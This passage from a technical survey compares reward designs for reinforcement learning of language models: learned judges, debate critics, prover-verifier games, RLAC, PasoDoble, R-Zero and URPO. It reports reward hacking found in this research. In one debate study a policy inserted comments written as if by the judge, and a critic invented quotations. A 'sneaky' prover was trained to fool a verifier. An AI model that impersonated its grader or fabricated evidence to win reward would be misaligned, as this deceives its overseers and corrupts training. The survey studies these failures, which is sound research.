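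A developer might try to skip the waiting period by training the judge beforehand. Wang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on assessments from a 32-billion-parameter model, then began reinforcement learning with it. Using the assessments learned this way as a reward made training unstable, and using them as guidance brought no lasting gain. They attribute this to a mismatch between the fixed examples and the situations the policy encounters as it changes. A frozen reward model has the same weakness.

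Two systems from October 2026 address the problem differently. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) co-trains a model that writes web pages with a critic that reads only the requirements and the source code. At first, the critic earns reward for predicting which requirements the page will meet when tested in a real browser. Later, it also earns reward when its advice leads to a better page. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model answers questions about sound recordings, and a copy of the model, updated only periodically, compares its lines of reasoning in pairs. The total reward still includes a reward for a correct answer, so the comparisons mainly separate good from bad reasoning among answers that would otherwise earn the same reward.

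### Proofs marked by experts

No rule can check a mathematical proof written in ordinary language, but mathematicians can. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a report by the company DeepSeek, used their marks to train a judge for proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests and had a model write proofs. Experts then gave a sample of these proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. The judge reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the mark, and its reward is

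1 − |predicted mark − expert's mark|

provided that it keeps to the format.

Under this reward, a judge that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if every fault it lists is imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the judge's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that inventing faults lowered the reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the judge's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks remained as accurate as before. Because the judge had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's scores, this increase is weaker evidence than fresh ratings from experts would have been. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), another developer's report, describes a similarly named addition to its judge, MetaRM, which improved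 results by 0.5 to 3% on every benchmark in a 200-step test.

The policy writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own proof. Its reward, again subject to the format, is

0.76 · judge's mark + 0.24 · accuracy of the self-assigned mark · meta-verifier's score

The policy gets a reward of 0 if it presents a worthless proof as perfect, and up to 0.24 if it identifies the proof as wrong and explains why. For a proof with a minor error, it gets up to 0.62 if it points out the error and at most 0.5 if it calls the proof perfect. The full reward of 1 requires a rigorous proof and a correct assessment, so the policy scores highest by looking for faults and repairing them before it finishes. Without this training, the policy tended to call its proofs correct even when the judge could easily find the flaws.

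In each round of training, Shao and colleagues first improved the judge and then started the policy from the judge's weights, so the two were versions of one model. As the policy improved, its errors became harder for the experts to find, and marking took longer. The judge therefore took over part of the marking. It analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every fault it reported. If enough analyses giving the proof its lowest mark passed this check, that mark became the label. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported faults, the label was 1. Unclear cases were sent to the experts or dropped from the data set.

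Repetition helps because the judge may occasionally find an error that it usually misses. If a single analysis finds a certain error 10% of the time, at least one of 64 independent analyses will find it 99.9% of the time. If a single analysis finds it only 1% of the time, the figure is 47%. If the judge cannot detect that kind of error at all, more analyses don't help, so the proof gets the label 1 and the next round trains the judge to approve the error. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced all the human ones. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

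The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the judge that trained the policy, unlike the report's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems. The contest results also took a lot of computation at test time. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

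DeepSeekMath-V2 is the strongest evidence so far that a learned judge can supply useful rewards where no program can check the answer. It is weaker evidence that co-training itself helps, because Shao and colleagues did not compare their judge with one that stayed fixed after the first round. Proofs also suit a learned judge unusually well, because people who can read a proof mostly agree on whether a step follows. By contrast, two editors may disagree about a short story without either being wrong.

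### Kimi K2's critic

The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K2, an open model it released in 2025. The model acts as its own critic on tasks without a verifiable reward, and the company's announcement gives writing a research report as an example.

*Kimi K2*, a blogger's summary of the technical report, describes how Moonshot trained K2's critic. Moonshot first fine-tuned the critic on public and in-house data about which answers people prefer. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, and the critic ranks them by comparing pairs according to a set of rubrics. K2 also answers prompts that have a checker, and Moonshot uses these answers to keep refining the critic. The checker therefore affects open-ended writing only indirectly, through what the critic learns from maths, code and similar tasks.

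*How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) presents the method as proof that rough categories can be useful in training on qualitative tasks. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the core rubric covers qualities such as clarity, fluent conversation and objectivity, and further rules forbid opening with praise or justifying the answer. These further rules seem meant to stop particular tricks. If so, Moonshot did not expect that updating the critic on checked answers would stop every trick on its own.

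The tutorial also describes the updates on checked answers as improving the critic's judgement on tasks that have no explicit reward. The design is meant to do this, but K2's good results can't confirm that it does, because the preference data and the rubrics also shaped the critic. A test of the claim would compare the critic's rankings of K2's latest essays or reports with human rankings, with and without the updates. No such comparison for K2 has been found.

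### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

If a judge is kept accurate on checkable tasks, some of that accuracy may carry over to uncheckable ones. An essay can contradict itself or misreport a number, and a judge that has learned to find such faults in maths solutions may also find them in essays. It may also learn from maths that a confident tone doesn't make an answer right.

Training the judge on checked answers can correct only the errors that show up in those answers. Suppose the policy discovers that ending an essay with a moving personal anecdote wins almost every comparison. Maths solutions contain no anecdotes, so training the judge on more checked maths won't make it score anecdotes lower. A frozen judge fails because of the same covariate shift. Here the judge's weights keep changing, but it learns nothing about the policy's new ways of winning essay comparisons.

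These works have measured transfer over shorter distances. RL Tango trained its judge on labels for whole solutions and tested it on finding errors in single steps. Its policy, trained on maths, also improved from 57.6% to 61.1% on average across problems in logic, code, common sense and tables. A program can check the answers to all of these problems, and RL Tango did not test the judge on them. DeepSeekMath-V2 measured its judge's transfer from proofs that experts had marked to harder proofs in the same subject.

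*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) included open-ended tasks, but it too measured only the policy. It varied the prompts and the reward source independently, using base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training on chat prompts with a learned reward model improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths with a checker. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Progress on open-ended tasks levelled off with a checker, whatever the prompts, and continued only with a reward model, especially on very open-ended prompts. Learning to write well differs from learning to judge writing, so the result is weak evidence about a separate judge. It is more relevant to K2, where one model both writes and judges, and has to get its standard for good writing from somewhere other than the checker.

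Checked prompts can also be used to train the policy without updating the judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes a run in which a learned judge scored 70% of the prompts and a checker scored the rest, but the mixture did not work. In another run, a reward for short reasoning cut the average reasoning length from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score went up, because the judge was given only the answers.

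*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that off-the-shelf judges built on strong general-purpose models consistently underrated expert human writing relative to fluent model prose, as did automatically generated rubrics. A policy trained on their scores would learn to write worse. Developers now train most such models heavily on maths and code, which suggests that skill at checkable tasks isn't enough to make a model a good judge of writing. But unlike K2's critic, these judges were not updated on checked answers during a run, so the finding doesn't test Moonshot's method.

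Some researchers co-train a critic for writing without using checkable tasks. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the critic suggests improvements, the policy revises its text, and another language model scores the result. The experiments compare three rewards for the critic, based on the quality of its criticism, whether the revision is better than the original, or both. All three depend on the scoring model's preferences, so they shift the problem of judging the writing to a model outside the training.

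Cooper's frozen judge was accurate on a fixed test set even while the policy exploited it. A critic could likewise agree with human readers on a fixed collection of essays but fail on the essays that the policy has learned to write to exploit it. To test for transfer, human readers would need to rank the policy's current answers repeatedly during the run.

Such rankings are expensive, but *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, which used checkers only to measure results, suggests a cheaper first step. A developer could update a judge on marked maths solutions while the policy also trains on programming problems that only the judge scores. A hidden test suite would show whether the judge stays accurate on code as the policy learns to exploit the judge. If its accuracy fell even on code, there would be little reason to expect it to hold up on essays.

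## What if the opponent is not the judge?

A co-trained judge looks for weaknesses in the policy's answers, and its scores also decide what counts as a weakness. When it forgets a trick or memorises its references, the standard for scoring answers changes too. Some researchers have therefore given the adversarial role to a third party, which may argue against an answer, name a fault in it, or set the questions. A frozen judge or a checker then gives the verdict.

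### Debate before a frozen judge

Debate was one of the forms in which Sutskever thought self-play had found a home. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems of competition level. The same policy plays both sides. As the solver, it writes a solution with a final answer. As the critic, it reads the solution and argues against it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both texts and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The rewards are:

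solver: share of votes that accept the answer

critic: 1 − that share

If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The judge stays frozen and has no access to the known answer, which Kenton and colleagues used only to measure the results. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon surpassed it, much as a new model would if its predecessor graded it.

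To measure reward hacking, they tracked how well the judge's verdicts agreed with the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If the judge accepts a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejects c right answers and d wrong ones,

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts all 75 right answers and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 95% and its MCC is 0.87. If the policy then learns to get 20 of the 25 wrong answers accepted, accuracy falls only to 80%, but the MCC falls to 0.40.

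When the policy trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, its reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and its accuracy peaked and then declined. It had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak:

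| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge and critic | 74.7 |
| Checker | 77.3 |

The critic closed 45% of the gap to a checker, which is only two points. This result comes from four runs with a critic, three without, and one with the checker. Staying near the peak matters more than the two points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

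Some of this stability may come from slower learning. Debate needed a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had changed less after the same number of steps. A run without a critic at the lower rate would show how much of the effect remains.

Freezing the judge prevents forgetting, but the critic can exploit the judge's fixed flaws just as the solver can. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. A word limit solved this problem, but it also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that Wells and colleagues, who worked on a similar set-up at the same time, saw accuracy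 rise while the critic won with spurious objections.

Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems. By the end it rarely conceded, although in most runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Rewards also outweighed instructions for the solver, which learned to solve problems correctly even when prompted to give wrong answers.

The opponent had to keep learning even though the judge didn't. In preliminary experiments, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without one. Allowing draws didn't help either, although RARO's design includes them. Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling, a problem in GANs, by matching solvers with critics from slightly earlier or later in the run, but found no clear cycling. Accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the run, and neither side improved consistently after that.

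Another experiment weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were most reliable when the solver could reply to the critic. With that reply, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and no reply. The arguments were often poor. Without the reply, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and when the solver could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations.

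A critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones may still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the known answers, and it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the right verdict. They suspect the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway.

### Prover-verifier games

An older family of games also trains the judge, using labels. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs a weak but trusted verifier with a stronger prover. The verifier is rewarded for reaching the right verdict. The prover tries to persuade it of a given answer, true or not, so the verifier does best by trusting only arguments it can check.

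*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models and school maths. A small verifier learned from correctness labels to predict whether a solution was right. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a policy trained only to be correct.

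Like Cooper's judge, the verifier is trained on checked answers, but some of the wrong ones come from an opponent, the sneaky prover. This prover is rewarded for finding new tricks that fool the verifier, so the verifier can train on them before the helpful prover comes to rely on them.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) criticises the theory behind these games by showing that reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable verifier. Training lowers the verifier's average loss, but a proof system has to withstand the most deceptive prover on every problem. A verifier that can be fooled on one problem in a thousand has a very low average loss, yet a prover that can identify those problems will fool it on every one. The same objection applies to the debate experiment, because the MCC is also an average.

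### An opponent that names one fault

In debate, the judge has to decide whether the critic's objection is sound. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, leave this decision to an outside check. They start from the fact that a long answer has to meet many requirements. Every claim in a biography should be true, for example, and a program should work on every input. Let R(y, c) be 1 if answer y meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is fully correct if

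min over c of R(y, c) = 1

so a single check is enough, provided that it tests the requirement most likely to fail. The critic learns to find this requirement. It names one fault, and a checker tests whether the fault is real:

fault confirmed: critic 1, policy 0

fault not confirmed: critic 0, policy 1

The critic therefore earns nothing for an invented fault, a problem that DeepSeekMath-V2 needed a second model to control.

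For biographies, the critic quotes a claim that it thinks is false and gives the number of the sentence. The checker first makes sure that the sentence really contains the claim, then compares the claim with Wikipedia. The policy trained on 120 people and wrote about 50 others in the test. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writing eight sentences about each person:

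| Method | True claims | False claims | Share true (%) | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3 | none |
| Frozen reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3 | none |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer checks than the method that tested every claim, and its biographies were slightly more accurate. Wu, Zhang and colleagues explain that checking less can work better because splitting a text into claims produces overlapping ones ("is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer", "is a renowned Hong Kong singer"), so one statement can count several times. With a 4-billion-parameter model, RLAC's accuracy averaged 83.1% over three runs, against 79.3% for the other method. The test used the same kind of Wikipedia check as the training, so it can't reveal mistakes in that check.

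For programs, the critic proposes a test input, and the checker runs both the policy's program and a reference solution on it and compares the outputs. In one example, the policy's function for resizing a drawing erased the drawing. The untrained critic proposed a test with an empty canvas, where the bug doesn't show, while the trained critic proposed one with a filled canvas. RLAC raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on a set of programming benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on the full test suites raised it to 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for the full suites, partly because it used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. But tests take little compute to run, so the saving matters less here than for biographies.

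Two further experiments on biographies, with the smaller model, show what the checker and the training of the critic contribute:

| Version | True claims | False claims | Share true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9 |
| Random verdicts instead of the checker | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7 |

Without a real checker, the policy became slightly worse than it was before training. With the frozen critic, the policy had the highest share of true claims, but it achieved this by making fewer claims. It had learned to leave out what the critic tends to object to.

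On programs, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy scored 92.1% on HumanEval with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of two problems out of 164. The fall in the frozen critic's success rate is therefore better evidence for training the critic than the final scores are.

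RLAC's critic can do less damage than a co-trained judge. It chooses what the checker examines, and can't lower the reward of a sound answer as long as the checker is right. It can fail only by missing a flaw, in which case the flawed answer gets full reward. Early in training, it missed flaws often enough that the share of true claims fell from 65.3% to 64.1% before rising.

### PasoDoble

An opponent can also challenge the policy by writing its questions. A fixed set of questions becomes less useful as the policy learns to answer them. A model that writes new ones can keep them difficult, but like the teacher in Noam Brown's example, it may set impossible questions.

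Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, introduced PasoDoble, which trains a proposer and a solver that start from the same base model. In a post about the project, Zhang and colleagues call it "GAN-style" and describe the models as improving "without any external supervision". The proposer reads a passage from a large collection of mathematical texts and writes a question together with its answer. The solver tries the question several times and earns 1 whenever it gives the proposer's answer. If p is the share of attempts that match, the proposer earns

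1.1 − p + 0.2 · novelty

where novelty is the share of its recent questions that don't resemble the new one. A question that the solver gets right 30% of the time earns 0.8 plus the novelty bonus, and one it gets right 90% of the time earns 0.2 plus the bonus. The proposer earns nothing if p is 0.2 or less, because its own answer is then probably wrong. It also earns nothing for a question too similar to its recent ones.

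The rule against low success rates works fairly well as a filter. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini solve samples of the questions. The proposer's answer agreed with GPT-5 mini's for 73% of the questions that the solver trained on, but for only 31% of those that the rule excluded. That still leaves about a quarter of the training answers wrong. The filter is least useful against mistakes that the proposer and solver both tend to make, which is a risk when they start as the same model.

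The collection of texts provides much of what the proposer knows. GPT-5 classified 40 to 50% of the questions as copied directly from the passage, and about half of the passages describe a method of solution. Nobody labels questions for PasoDoble, but it is hard to call this training without supervision when the model can copy problems from textbooks and homework sheets. The table shows what each part contributed for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

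| Version | Average on six sets of maths problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 35.3 |
| After preliminary fine-tuning | 41.5 |
| PasoDoble without the texts | 46.2 |
| PasoDoble with a frozen proposer | 46.8 |
| PasoDoble, players updated in turn | 50.3 |
| PasoDoble, players updated together | 51.2 |

Six of the advertised 16 points came from the preliminary fine-tuning, which taught the models the required format. Training the proposer added about four points, and the texts added five. The texts made performance worse for the two smallest models, with 0.5 and 0.6 billion parameters, perhaps because the proposer couldn't answer questions about texts that were too difficult for it. The main comparison omits ordinary reinforcement learning on problems from the same texts, so it doesn't show whether a developer needs an opponent.

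A 1.7-billion-parameter solver kept improving for 360 steps, but not steadily. Its accuracy on Math500 rose from 44.5% to about 63% in the first 120 steps, then fluctuated between 61% and 67%.

### R-Zero

Zhang and colleagues present PasoDoble as an improvement on R-Zero, which takes even less from outside. In the version described by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, a challenger writes maths questions without any source texts. The solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If a share p of the answers match this label, the challenger earns

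1 − 2 · |p − ½|

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, which is also where right-or-wrong rewards vary most and GRPO has the most to learn from. The challenger gets nothing for a question on which all ten answers agree. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven of its ten answers agreed.

The challenger and the solver take turns, and in each iteration the solver trains for 15 steps. Huang, Yu and colleagues followed a 4-billion-parameter model for four iterations and had Gemini check the labels:

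| Solver steps | Average maths score (%) | Labels that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6 | none used |
| 15 | 48.1 | 71.0 |
| 30 | 48.4 | 56.2 |
| 45 | 49.1 | 48.8 |
| 60 | 46.5 | 42.2 |

Most of the gain came in the first iteration, and the score dropped in the fourth, though it stayed above the starting point. A separate check with GPT-4o put label accuracy higher but found the same decline, from 79% to 63% over three iterations. As the challenger succeeds in writing harder questions, the solver's majority answer, which serves as the label, is more often wrong.

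Huang, Yu and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the eventual drop. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first iteration, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, whereas the larger model was still improving with fewer than half correct. They suspect that training a model only on its own output makes the output less varied or amplifies the model's biases. But a larger model may tolerate more wrong labels, so wrong labels could still be the main cause.

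Using separate models to set and answer the questions delayed the decline. When one model did both, its score peaked after the first iteration, when only 63.4% of its labels were correct. PasoDoble also scored about three points higher with two models than with one.

R-Zero's early plateau more likely comes from the source of its answers than from training the two models separately instead of against each other, which is the explanation Zhang and colleagues give. R-Zero's solver supplies its own labels, while PasoDoble's proposer can draw on a text. Zhang and colleagues found that PasoDoble did about as well when its players took turns learning as when they learned together, and they describe R-Zero as a variant of the turn-taking version. The two papers used different sets of problems, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

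Other systems in which models set their own questions rely on an outside environment. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes and solves programming tasks, and code verifies the results. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the question-setter and the solver depend on an external search environment.

### What still comes from outside

| Design | What decides the reward | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
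| Debate | A frozen judge | The judge's ability and a limit on the critic's length |
| Prover-verifier games | A verifier trained on labels | Correctness labels |
| RLAC | A checker that tests one fault | Wikipedia, or reference programs |
| PasoDoble | The proposer's answer | Mathematical texts |
| R-Zero | The solver's most common answer | Nothing after the base model |

Only debate could be applied to a short story without further changes. RLAC would need a way to confirm that a scene is dull, and a question-setter would need an answer key. Huang, Yu and colleagues restrict R-Zero to domains where correctness can be objectively verified. But the debate experiment used maths, where a critic can point to a wrong step and the judge can redo the calculation. On subjective tasks, Kenton and colleagues expect a language-model judge to have much more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely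 persuasive one.

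## Can the pair stay grounded with nothing outside it?

R-Zero used nothing external after the base model, and its labels became less accurate with every iteration. A better game between the policy and the judge would not fix this if the reward still depended only on how the two models' statements compare. A symmetry argument shows that no such reward can favour true answers over false ones. A pair trained this way has to rely on what both models learned before the game began, and training can overwrite that.

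### Exchanging right and wrong

Suppose the policy answers "Canberra" or "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and the judge accepts one of the two. Their rewards depend only on who agrees with whom and how often. If we swap the two cities everywhere, the policy writes "Sydney" exactly as often as it used to write "Canberra", and the judge accepts "Sydney" wherever it used to accept "Canberra". The swap doesn't change which answers match, so both models get the same rewards as before. If neither could gain by changing its behaviour before the swap, neither can gain by changing it afterwards.

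Right and wrong answers can also be swapped on all questions at once. For every equilibrium in which the policy writes right answers and the judge accepts them, there is another in which the policy writes wrong answers and the judge accepts those. Both give the models the same rewards, so the rewards don't favor the correct one. Adding a critic, or a second judge to grade the first, doesn't help if their rewards also depend only on how the models' statements compare, because swapping right and wrong for all of them still leaves every reward the same.

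A reward rule can treat the two answers differently without favouring the truth. A bonus for short answers, for example, would favour "Sydney". To favour "Canberra" because it is true, the reward has to depend on something that would have been different if Sydney were the capital. Reference answers, correctness labels and confirmed errors all meet this condition, but a judge's consistency doesn't. AlphaZero's rewards meet it too, because they depend on the rules of chess.

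### Two answers and a majority vote

Suppose a question has a right answer, A, and a wrong one, B. The judge names one of them and gets a reward of 1 if the policy writes that answer more often than the other. The policy gets a reward of 1 when it writes the answer the judge named. If the policy always writes A and the judge always names A, both get the full reward, and either would lose by switching alone. The same is true if they both always choose B. GRPO can't leave either outcome, because the answers in a group are identical and all get the same reward.

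The outcome depends on where the pair starts. Suppose the judge already rewards the majority answer, and each update multiplies that answer's probability by e before rescaling. If the policy starts with A at 60%, the next three updates raise it to 80, 92 and 97%, whereas if A starts at 40%, they lower it to 20, 8 and 3%. Chance also matters when the start is close to even. With A at 60%, B still wins the vote in 27% of groups of nine answers.

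If learning on one question didn't affect any other, a majority-vote reward could raise accuracy only to what the untrained model would score by taking a vote among many of its answers. If a model gets each of 60 questions right 70% of the time and each of another 40 right 30% of the time, its average accuracy is 54%. Training until every vote is unanimous makes it always right on the 60 and always wrong on the 40, which raises its accuracy to 60%. The trained model doesn't need a vote to reach that score, but it no longer gives any right answers to the 40 harder questions. Before training, five attempts at one of those questions would have included at least one right answer 83% of the time.

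A real model uses the same weights for every question, which can help or hurt. A sound method learned on the easier questions may make the correct answer the most common one on some of the harder questions. But the model can also earn the reward while ignoring the questions, since a policy that answers "7" to everything always agrees with itself.

### Pre-training as an anchor

In practice, developers start with a pre-trained model rather than a random pair. The model has read many texts that call Canberra the capital and few that call Sydney the capital, so it starts much nearer to the true equilibrium than to its mirror image. Under the symmetry argument, training from such a start could still succeed, but the game itself doesn't help select the true equilibrium.

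A pre-trained judge may also have information that the policy's majority vote doesn't capture, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Someone who can't factor 8,633 can still check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, call this asymmetry "the only free lunch available" to a research programme like theirs. But they note that nobody knows how to turn a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into something a program can check, and that a format that makes answers checkable may exclude good reasoning that doesn't fit it.

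In one test of how well a model can check its own work, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for short Python problems, then scored them without running them. The problems' test suites showed which programs worked. When Haiku chose between two of its own programs, its choices achieved 83.5% of the test score that perfect choices would have. When it chose among 32, that share fell to 72.9%. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell only from 85.5% to 82.1%, which could be due to chance.

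So a pre-trained judge can check work, and a better model checks it better. But the judge already makes mistakes on ordinary output that a policy could exploit. Reddy M and Karmakar looked through the 32 programs that Haiku had written for each problem, none of them meant to deceive. For 13% of the problems on which the programs differed in quality, at least one program got 0.8 or more from Haiku and 0.2 or less from the tests. Reinforcement learning on Haiku's scores would make such programs more common.

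### How long the anchor holds

Pre-training stores what a model knows in its weights, and co-training changes those weights. Suppose the policy writes the right answer, A, only 30% of the time, but the judge is better at checking and at first names A with probability q = 0.8. The judge again earns its reward for naming the policy's majority answer. Let each update multiply

the policy's odds of A by e^(h(2q − 1))

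the judge's odds of A by e^(−k) while the policy mostly writes B, and by e^k once it mostly writes A

where h and k are the speeds at which the policy and the judge learn. The judge's verdicts move the policy towards A, while the judge's own reward moves the judge towards B.

With both learning speeds at 0.1, the policy's share of A rises from 30% to 41% over 14 updates. By then the judge names A less than half the time, and both models move towards B. If the policy learns three times as fast as the judge, A becomes the majority answer after six updates, and both models end at A. For this starting point, the policy has to learn roughly twice as fast as the judge for both models to end at A, the true answer.

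Accuracy rises at first in both cases, so an early gain is poor evidence that the pair will stay grounded. Updating the judge more slowly makes its knowledge last longer. Freezing it preserves that knowledge indefinitely, but also preserves the mistakes that the model can exploit.

The KL penalty offers a different way to preserve what the models knew. The starting model stays fixed, so the penalty is an external anchor and breaks the symmetry. Suppose the starting model writes A 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. With a reward of 1 for the accepted answer and a price of λ for moving, the best policy's odds of A are

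1.5 · e^(1/λ) if the judge accepts A

1.5 · e^(−1/λ) if the judge accepts B

The wrong outcome is stable only if B is the majority answer in the second case. A penalty of 2.5 is just large enough to prevent this, but it also limits the policy to writing A at most 69% of the time, even when the judge accepts A. If the starting model is right 90% of the time, a much smaller penalty is enough, and the policy can write A almost 99% of the time. The penalty therefore works best on questions the starting model already answered well, and it preserves the error where the starting model's majority answer is wrong.

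In practice, developers often set the penalty far too low to have these effects. URPO removes it, and RACE and EvoRS set it to 0.001. In the example above, a penalty of 0.001 would leave both outcomes stable.

### Models that reward themselves

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) made a language model the judge of its own answers. In such methods, as Lu, Wang and colleagues describe them in *URPO* (2026), the model rates several of its answers and trains to favour the ones it rated highest, often over several rounds that also improve its judging. They report a recognised limitation, that the model's judging can fall behind its writing, so the gains level off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) responded by adding a meta-judge, which critiques the judge's decisions. A meta-judge can bring out knowledge that the judge has but doesn't use, but it can't supply a standard that all the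 roles lack, because right and wrong can be swapped for a meta-judge too.

Lu and colleagues' method, URPO, also uses one model as policy and judge, but gives it outside information in both roles. A third of the training data is maths and coding problems with a checker. Another third is answers ranked by people or other models. The model scores these answers and gets a reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well its order agrees with the known one. For example, if it ranks three answers and orders two of the three pairs correctly, the reward is 1/3. The last third is open-ended prompts. The model writes eight answers to each, scores all eight at once, and trains on its own scores. It starts on these prompts only after 100 steps on the other two kinds of data, so that it learns to judge first.

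With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, URPO worked better than training against a separate frozen reward model. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions graded here by GPT-4o, the base model scored 41.6, the policy trained with the frozen reward model scored 42.2, and URPO scored 44.8. When Lu and colleagues left out the open-ended prompts, the score fell to 31.4. The model's own rewards therefore helped with general instructions, at least by GPT-4o's grading, while the judge kept learning from other data.

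They then varied the data to see what made the model a good judge. The table shows its score on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better answer:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2 |
| Checkable problems and open-ended prompts | 62.4 |
| Ranked answers and open-ended prompts | 84.7 |
| Ranked answers and checkable problems | 85.2 |
| Ranked answers only, as a separate reward model | 83.6 |

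Without ranked answers, the model remained a poor judge. It improved a little overall, but its score on safety questions fell from 65.8 to 61.4. Lu and colleagues conclude that, at least when training starts from a base model, self-generated rewards alone are not enough to produce a reliable judge.

The experiment doesn't quite test that claim, because the second row still includes maths and code with a checker, so the rewards were not purely self-generated. A model with no outside information might do worse, though the table can't show by how much. Lu and colleagues also don't report how well the policy from that run wrote, so it isn't clear what damage the poor judge did. The judge failed to learn something it could have learned from ranked answers, but it did not collapse.

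URPO's best-known result also calls for caution, because it shows that practice on checkable problems helps a judge but not that self-rewarding does. Lu and colleagues report that the model became a better judge than the reward model it replaced, scoring 85.2 against 83.6. But the higher score comes from the run without open-ended prompts, in which the model never trained on its own scores.

Pre-training also mattered. When Lu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, training became unstable and performance collapsed. The same training worked on a version of the model that had already been trained extensively on reasoning data. They infer that a base model needs a "seed" of competence for this kind of training to succeed.

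### Refitting a judge on test results

Reddy M and Karmakar tested more directly what a co-trained judge should learn from. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on short Python problems, in four runs that differed only in the reward. In three of them, the judge was a linear formula that scored a program from superficial features of its text and syntax. They chose such a weak judge so that the policy would soon exploit it. They first fitted the judge to the test results of 1,600 programs written by the untrained policy.

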